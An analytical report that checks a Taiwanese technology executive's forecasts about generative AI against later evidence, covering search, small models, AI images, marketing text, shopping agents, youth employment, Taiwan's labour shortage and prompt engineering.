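In December 2022 Chien told Lin and Wu that ChatGPT was unsuitable as a search engine because its answers weren't up to date, lacked order and came without sources. These criticisms were fair at the time, but engineers could fix the faults by connecting the model to a search engine, and Microsoft did so in Bing within two months. Paying ChatGPT users got web browsing in late September 2023, at about the time Chien was warning radio listeners not to trust ChatGPT for train times. In October 2024 OpenAI added a search function with links to sources.

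Chien's description was right, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict the next two years. He did better in the radio interview, when he called ChatGPT an advanced search engine that saves users from reading the pages themselves. Many people now use it in roughly that way.

In the same December interview, he thought ChatGPT was already a threat to the big technology companies and expected them to put resources into similar systems. The second prediction came true almost immediately, when Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, but it was also easy to make. There is no measure of the threat, and Google's search advertising was still growing in 2025.

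### Small language models

In September 2023 Chien expected small language models to rise quickly over the following year and to help companies make deeper use of generative AI, according to 新電子's *ChatGPT引領語言對話人機介面新時代* (2023). Small models have fewer parameters, so they are cheaper to run and can fit on a company's own computers. He said on the radio that the demand came from companies that were afraid of leaking their data to ChatGPT and wanted to train their own models. In March 2023 he had already told manufacturers to learn fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on their own material. He called it "raising little ghosts", after the folk practice of keeping a spirit to do one's bidding.

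The rise of small models had already begun when Chien spoke. Microsoft's *The Small Models Revolution* (2023) presented phi-1.5, a model with one billion parameters that could rival others ten times its size. The models arrived by the deadline of September 2024. By then, Google had released small Gemma models, Microsoft had released Phi-3, and Apple had announced a small model to run on its phones.

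The use of small models inside companies is harder to date. According to 刘霞, in *小型语言模型*, Forbes was still calling them AI's "next big thing" in November 2024, which suggests they hadn't yet spread. Chien's reasoning has held up, though. Kai-Lung Hua, a Taiwanese computer scientist, also argues in 台灣事實查核中心's *AI能寫程式、讀財報、做PPT,如何在時代洪流中不被取代?* that a small model can run in a closed system, which suits factories, banks and hospitals that can't let their data out. Chien's forecast was partly right, since the models arrived on time but deeper use in companies probably came later than he predicted.

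### Images and marketing text

In his boldest numerical claims, Chien told the radio audience that AI had already made 15 billion images, about a third as many as there were on Instagram, and that the number of AI images would very likely match Instagram's by the end of 2023.

Chien's extrapolation was almost certainly not borne out. If 15 billion images were a third of Instagram's total, Instagram had about 45 billion, and AI would have had to make another 30 billion in roughly three months to match it. The popular image generators had taken about a year and a half to make the first 15 billion. Their rate of output would have had to rise more than tenfold, and there is no sign that it did. Chien probably borrowed the 15 billion figure, since the image company Everypixel had published the same number that August, but the extrapolation seems to be his own.

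He then began a forecast for three years ahead, and the host finished his sentence by saying that all images would be machine-made. Chien agreed that this was about the right way to think of it. The three years ended in autumn 2026, and this forecast was not borne out either, since people still take enormous numbers of photographs. It would hold only if every photo that a phone has touched up with AI counted as machine-made. Chien did call beauty filters AI later in the interview, but by that definition most selfies were already machine-made in 2023, so he would not have been predicting a change. His more modest expectation, that people would lose the ability to tell human images from machine-made ones, has held up much better, although he gave no measure for it.

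Chien expected the machine-written share of marketing text to rise from 2% to 30% by 2030. These are almost certainly Gartner's numbers with the wrong year. In *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), Gartner predicted that machines would generate 30% of large organisations' outbound marketing messages by 2025, up from less than 2% in 2022. Chien may have taken the 2030 date from another prediction on the same list, about a blockbuster film made mostly by AI. The error gave his forecast five extra years, whereas the year on his smart speaker slide was apparently too early, which made that forecast harder.

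The verdict is "not yet due, borrowed", but the 30% figure now looks low. One of Chien's January 2026 slides shows AI-written web content overtaking human-written content at the end of 2024. This matches a study by the marketing firm Graphite, which ran a sample of English web articles through an AI detector and classed about half of the new ones as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and web articles aren't marketing messages, but if the result is even roughly right, Gartner's original date was probably closer than Chien's.

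### Shopping and agents

Chien also expected online shopping to become conversational. Instead of typing search terms, customers would tell a Taiwanese shopping site such as momo or PChome what they wanted, much as they would talk to a shopkeeper. He gave no deadline. Amazon began testing a shopping assistant called Rufus in February 2024, and by January 2026 Chien could list shopping services inside Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. He was right that such services would exist, but he never said what share of shopping would work this way. His slide cited a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 71% of consumers said they wanted generative AI in their shopping, but that figure doesn't show how many use it.

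Chien seems to have missed who would control conversations with customers. He pictured customers talking to the shop, but three of his own examples are American AI services that stand between the two. He had worried about this kind of platform in 2017.

His newer forecasts are about AI agents. In June 2026 he cited a Gartner estimate that AI would act as an intermediary in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, and suggested that advertisers might have to aim at agents instead of people. As a director of Appier, he has an interest in how advertising changes. Gartner's estimate can't be checked until 2028, and much will depend on whether a chatbot that gives a buyer a list of suppliers counts as an "intermediary". He also thought the Taiwanese public would begin to feel the effect of specialised agents, in fields such as finance and law, within a few months. That period is nearly over,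 but the forecast is too vague to score because "feel" could mean many things.

At the medical university in June, Chien said he expected AI simulation to cut the development of a new drug from ten years to five or less. The forecast may have come from a language model, because a slide he showed in January gave a 50% cut in the time for drug discovery and was labelled "Answer by Gemini". Discovery is only the first part of developing a drug, and trials on patients take years and are much harder to speed up by simulation. Chien set no deadline, and it is too early to judge the forecast.

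### Errors of timing

Chien underestimated how soon models would gain new abilities and overestimated how quickly and completely some uses would take over. He treated ChatGPT's weaknesses in reasoning and search as more lasting than they were, and he predicted that AI-generated images would replace all others in three years. His timing was best on driverless taxis and small models, which engineers already had working in some form when he made his forecasts. There are too few dated forecasts to be confident in this pattern.

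In March 2023, Chien told TechOrange's manufacturing forum that the fields with the most data online become intelligent first. This rule fits programming and advertising text, where AI advanced quickly, and household robots, which haven't arrived. It doesn't explain AI's progress in mathematics, because the web has far less research mathematics than advertising.

AI probably advanced quickly in mathematics for a different reason. A computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can practise on many problems without new human examples. In his 2017 Tamkang speech, Chien had already pointed out that AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and concluded that AI can generate its own data in some fields.

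## Jobs, skills and the demand for AI talent

In the autumn 2023 radio interview, Chien applied his rule about online data to jobs. Because the web is full of program code, advertising and help pages, he expected AI to affect programmers, marketers and customer-service staff first, and immediately. He thought it would affect lawyers and doctors too. Lawyers who bill by the hour would earn less from contracts, but the junior staff who prepare material for lawyers and doctors would suffer more. He expected people who work with their hands or face to face to be fairly safe, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's transcript.

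He gave no measure, but "immediately" means three years is ample time. A fair test is whether demand for work in his three fields had fallen by late 2026, and by more than demand for physical work.

### Freelancers

Chien's own evidence is the line "AI steals 21% of freelance jobs" in his January 2026 slides. The figure comes from *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), a study of job posts on a large freelancing platform. The Decoder reports that the data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. The study compared posts for work that AI could easily automate, mainly writing and coding, with posts for "manual-intensive" work, before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months, posts for the easily automated work had fallen by 21% relative to posts for the manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

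The slide overstates this result. The 21% is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean a fifth of all freelance jobs disappeared. The effect on individual freelancers may also be smaller than the fall in posts suggests. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the fall in writing posts at 30% but describes research in which freelancers in exposed writing work got only 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less.

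The study is also weak evidence that Chien foresaw the change he described. He was right about it, but the study's data end before the radio interview, so the change had already begun. The study can't show that physical work is safer either, because even the "manual" jobs on this kind of platform, such as video editing, are mostly done at a computer.

His list fits more recent data less well. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork, a freelancing platform, in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. The table shows how some fields' shares of all Upwork posts changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

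| Field | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Web development | −1.98 |
| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Customer service and tech support | +0.11 |
| Digital marketing | +0.19 |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.49 |
| Mobile development | +2.27 |

Writing and web development fit Chien's forecast, but customer service, marketing and contract law don't. In contract law, he had expected AI to take work from lawyers. Mobile development's share of posts rose more than web development's fell, so it's hard to say that programmers as a whole did worse that year. However, a field's share can rise even as its number of posts falls.

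From early 2023 to late 2025, 43 of 63 fields lost share if people used ChatGPT heavily for them and gained share otherwise. The other 20 did the opposite. The research comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which would both like to show that freelancers and AI go well together, but they still reported large losses in writing.

### Young employees

Freelance work is a small and unusual part of the economy. For ordinary employees, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The researchers followed a fixed set of firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, split them into five groups, and tracked employment by age.

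They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment for these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

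Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do those tasks.

News reports of the 2025 version, such as Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, gave a fall of 13%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 19%, because the researchers have since changed their main measure. On the current measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by about four points in a year.

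The main dispute is over the cause. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* attributes the pattern to the sharp rise in American interest rates, which reduced hiring in many of the same fields. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. That answers most of the objection. But they concede in their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller effect. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

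Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

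*AI時代，孩子該學甚麼？* (王柏林, 何杏研 and 趙藝婷, 2026) reports that full-time vacancies suitable for graduates in Hong Kong fell from about 80,000 in 2022 to 31,000 in 2025, with junior programming among the worst hit. The Hong Kong government names automation as one of the main causes. There are almost certainly other causes as well, because vacancies fell so far in three years and began falling before most firms had used a language model.

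Chien's forecast about the first wave was partly right. The early job losses among young American employees were most notable in software development and customer service, two of the three fields he named, and writing for marketing has suffered too. But experienced workers in the same fields have mostly kept their jobs, and marketing as a whole hasn't clearly shrunk.

His remark about junior staff was more accurate than his list of occupations, because age mattered so much. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that junior jobs often consist of routine research, analysis and writing that AI can now largely do, which is close to the reason Chien gave. But he was talking about law and medicine, and most of this evidence is about office work in general. This forecast also partly came true.

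Physical work has been safer so far, as he expected. Employment of young Americans grew in occupations less exposed to AI, and jobs such as home health aide held steady or grew. But his slides also show a driverless taxi and a warehouse robot that carries boxes, both reasons to doubt that this will last.

### 300 million jobs and 30% of the day

The radio host brought up the claim that AI would affect 300 million white-collar jobs. Chien accepted the number but said that "affected" did not mean "replaced" and that the good effects would outweigh the bad. The Taipei Times reported that he used the figure himself the following March and credited it to Goldman Sachs.

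Goldman estimated in 2023 that generative AI could expose work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs to automation. This figure measures the amount of work. A quarter of the tasks in 1.2 billion jobs would give the same total, so the number of people affected would be far higher than 300 million.

By January 2026 Chien was showing a much smaller Goldman figure, under a heading that said AI affected 2.5% of white-collar work. The figure was Goldman's estimate of the share of American jobs at risk if every company used AI as some already did and cut staff to match. It measures something different from the earlier figure, so the lower number doesn't show a retreat.

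Chien was right that AI hasn't replaced workers on a large scale. The American Action Forum, a think tank in Washington, cites studies from Goldman Sachs, MIT and Yale that also find no marked displacement. But the 300 million forecast, which Chien took from another source, is too vague to score, because almost any change to a job would count as an effect.

Chien also said that better tools might free 30% of a worker's day, a number that is easier to test. He named no source, but he may have had in mind McKinsey's estimate from a few months earlier that automation could take over up to 30% of American working hours by 2030.

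Measured savings have been much smaller. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites research in which an AI assistant made customer-support agents 15% more productive on average, which would let them finish the same work in about 13% less time. Language models are well suited to that job. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that users across eleven occupations in Denmark saved about 3% of their time. Bick, Blandin and Deming put the saving at 5.4% of working hours in an American survey in late 2024.

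Agents have improved a lot since those surveys, and some programmers probably save more than 30% now. Chien set no deadline, so his claim is too vague to score, but his figure was several times too high for the average worker in the first two years.

He also undercut it in the same answer by saying that AI would raise the pass mark from 60 to 80, because everybody would hand in better work. If employers expect more, workers will spend the hours they save on meeting the new standard. There is some anecdotal support for this in the Hong Kong article, where personnel managers say that a beautifully written application letter now counts against the applicant. Chien's point that 81 is no better than 80 when a machine gives everyone 80 explains their reaction rather well.

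### A shortage of workers

Chien forecast that people in Taiwan should worry about a shortage of workers, not unemployment. He based this on Japan, which he said had too old a population and too few children to staff new industries when the internet arrived. He expected Taiwan to go the same way and need AI to make each worker more productive.

Official figures support his forecast, at least for 2023 and 2024. Unemployment averaged 3.48% in 2023 and 3.38% in 2024, the lowest in more than twenty years, while employers in industry and services had over 200,000 unfilled jobs. But the forecast was fairly safe. Births in Taiwan fell from about 305,000 in 2000 to 135,000 in 2024, so the shortage was easy to foresee, and the export boom would have made workers scarce with or without AI.

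Unemployment among Taiwanese in their early twenties has been above 10% for years, higher than the national average. If AI reduces hiring in Taiwan, as it seems to have done in America, this group would be the most affected.

Chien's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. Taiwan's unfilled jobs are largely in factories, shops, restaurants and construction, but he forecasts that AI will mainly affect office work and spare manual work. Taiwan already has enough office workers, so freeing more of them would do little to fill the vacancies unless they retrained as builders and cooks. In his January 2026 slides, Chien deals with this by adding robots to the list of ways in which AI could "save Taiwan", but robots that could fill those jobs are not yet common.

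### Using ChatGPT in Taiwan

In March 2024 Chien warned that Taiwan was falling behind because few Taiwanese used ChatGPT. He cited a survey in which Americans made up about 11% of ChatGPT users, followed by India, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines.

This was a poor use of the numbers, because the survey ranked countries by their share of all users. Taiwan has about 0.3% of the world's population, so it could never rank near the top, however keen its people were.

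At Tamkang University on 9 April, Chien said that only 25% of people in Taiwan used ChatGPT, according to 淡江時報. He meant this as a criticism. But the Pew Research Center had found in February that 23% of American adults had ever used it, so if the two surveys measured roughly the same thing, Taiwan was about level with the United States.

The warning described the present, and its only forecast, that companies not yet using AI for marketing or analysis were "already on the back foot", is too vague to score. He has since dropped the warning. In his October 2026 column for 數位時代, he wrote that Taiwanese companies use AI reasonably well but can't yet design it.

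### Training and hiring

Chien was already discussing talent in 2017. On 27 September that year, the magazine Inside ran an article about him with the headline that a family with two children should send one abroad to earn money and keep the other to look after the home. *2017人工智慧年會筆記* includes this headline. In his talk that November, Chien suggested spreading software people across different fields instead of keeping them together. This report doesn't assess the accuracy of either suggestion because both are advice, not forecasts.

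His January 2018 slide deck, *Opportunities & Challenges in Building AI Startups*, made a case that is easier to check. It cited Taiwanese programmers' seventh-place world ranking on HackerRank, a site that scores people on how fast and accurately they solve coding problems. That was a reasonable measure of talent at the time. Eight years later, he reported in his slides that AI had reached gold-medal standard in a world programming contest, which rewards the same skill.

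Chien announced Google's plan for Taiwan two months after the 2018 slides. He promised more than 300 new staff that year, AI programming lessons for more than 5,000 students, and digital marketing training for 50,000 businesses and students. Press coverage made the plan sound more specialised than it was. Li's *Google to invest in Taiwan's AI talent evolution* opens with "at least 300 AI engineers", but later quotes Chien saying that the vacancies ranged from software and hardware to administration.

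By May, Google had opened a classroom in Tainan for a year of courses, according to its Taiwan blog, but they taught digital marketing rather than AI. For the AI lessons, Google planned to train teachers with its Machine Learning Crash Course, which takes about 15 hours, and have them teach the material to others. The course covers the basics but doesn't prepare someone to build a language model. Even if Google met every target, the plan would have done little to ease the shortage of specialists that Chien described five years later.

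Alongside the announcement, Chien told reporters that he expected Taiwan to become Google's "global strategic center for AI in the long term". The forecast was partly borne out, on the hardware side. In November 2025 Google opened an engineering centre in Taipei for AI hardware, its largest outside the United States, but its AI models come mainly from teams in California and London.

In March 2023 Chien said that Taiwan had too few specialists in language AI, as Lin and Lu reported. His January 2026 slides still listed a shortage of software talent among Taiwan's three main challenges, and in the October 2026 column he calls talent the biggest bottleneck for companies trying to change. His view has been consistent, but he is a director of companies that hire such people, and employers nearly always say that good staff are hard to find. A real shortage should raise pay and leave posts empty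 for longer, but he cites no evidence of either.

Chien makes a better argument in the column when he compares using AI to installing an air conditioner, which is a useful skill but doesn't give a company anything of its own to sell. He expects the ability to learn new tools to stop standing out in "3 to 5 years", after which creativity will matter more. That forecast is due in October 2029 at the earliest, and someone will have to choose a measure before it can be scored.

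He also asks how newcomers will gain experience if companies stop hiring them. He answers that schools should simulate the workplace, teaching through projects instead of textbook chapters. This answer takes more account of the Stanford result than his optimistic view in 2023 did. It is very uncertain whether a simulated office can replace a first job, because much of what juniors learn comes from colleagues and clients who behave in ways no teacher planned.

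### Prompt engineering

Chien said on the radio that prompting was the world's newest occupation and the one with the best prospects. A prompt engineer writes and tests instructions for a language model. This view was common in 2023, and a few companies advertised such jobs at very high salaries.

Chien's forecast did not hold up. Searches for prompt engineer jobs on the recruitment site Indeed peaked in April 2023, before Chien spoke, and then fell by about four fifths, as Bousquette reported in *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete* (2025). When Microsoft asked 31,000 workers which new roles their companies were considering, prompt engineer ranked second to last.

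Prompting proved a poor basis for a profession for two reasons. Models became much better at inferring what people want, so careful wording mattered less. Prompting also became something everybody does, so it no longer set specialists apart. Chien correctly said in the same interview that all white-collar workers would have to learn to ask ChatGPT good questions, but he did not foresee what this would mean for prompting as a profession.

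Chin and colleagues found that clients on Upwork set fixed budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same field and month. The tasks that made up a growing share of those AI projects were ones that deliver a finished product, such as producing videos, running marketing campaigns and connecting AI to a company's software.

### One-person companies

If one person with a team of AI agents can deliver a finished product, that person might not need colleagues. On 19 November 2026, Chien told founders in Taipei that such one-person companies suit Silicon Valley but not Taiwan. According to 數位時代, he noted that 19 of 100 start-ups chosen that year by Y Combinator, an American investor in new companies, had only one member. Silicon Valley has a global market and plenty of professional services to support a lone founder. Taiwan's international business is mostly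 in hardware, which takes a team.

The point about hardware is sound, since one person can't easily design, certify and manufacture a device, but the point about software is weaker. A lone founder in Taipei can rent the same models and sell through the same app stores as one in San Francisco, and AI makes legal and accounting help cheaper.

Chien used to favor something like the one-person company. In 2023 he argued that software was the answer to Taiwan's falling population because a few people could serve the whole world without leaving home. He may have changed his mind after watching Taiwanese software firms struggle abroad, but if so, it would help to know what he saw.

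The claim is too vague to score as a forecast. One successful solo founder in Taiwan wouldn't refute it, and Chien didn't say how many would.

### "Those who use AI will replace those who do not"

In his April 2024 talk at Tamkang, Chien said that AI may not replace our jobs, but people who use AI will replace people who don't. The saying was already in circulation, and the economist Richard Baldwin had said much the same at a conference in May 2023.

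The saying has no date, but a bigger problem is that no change in employment could prove it wrong. Suppose a firm has three copywriters, gives one of them an AI system and dismisses the other two. It would be accurate to say either that AI replaced the two or that the colleague who uses it did.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't settle it either, because people who take up AI early tend to be better educated and more ambitious, and would probably have done better anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note a similar problem with studies that compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Once nearly everybody uses AI, few non-users are left to be replaced.

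The available evidence doesn't fit the saying well. Young people are among the heaviest users of AI, yet their employment has fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI, while that of older colleagues has not. Experience seems to have protected workers more than skill with AI tools has.

Taiwan FactCheck Center reported that by 2025 Chien was making a stronger claim, that AI gives 1% of people 99% of the opportunities and abilities. This is also too vague to score, since nobody can count abilities. In the customer-support study, less experienced workers gained the most from AI, which narrowed the gap between them and the best. That might not hold for people who run dozens of AI agents at once. To find out, researchers would need to follow people of the same age, job and education who differ only in how they use AI.
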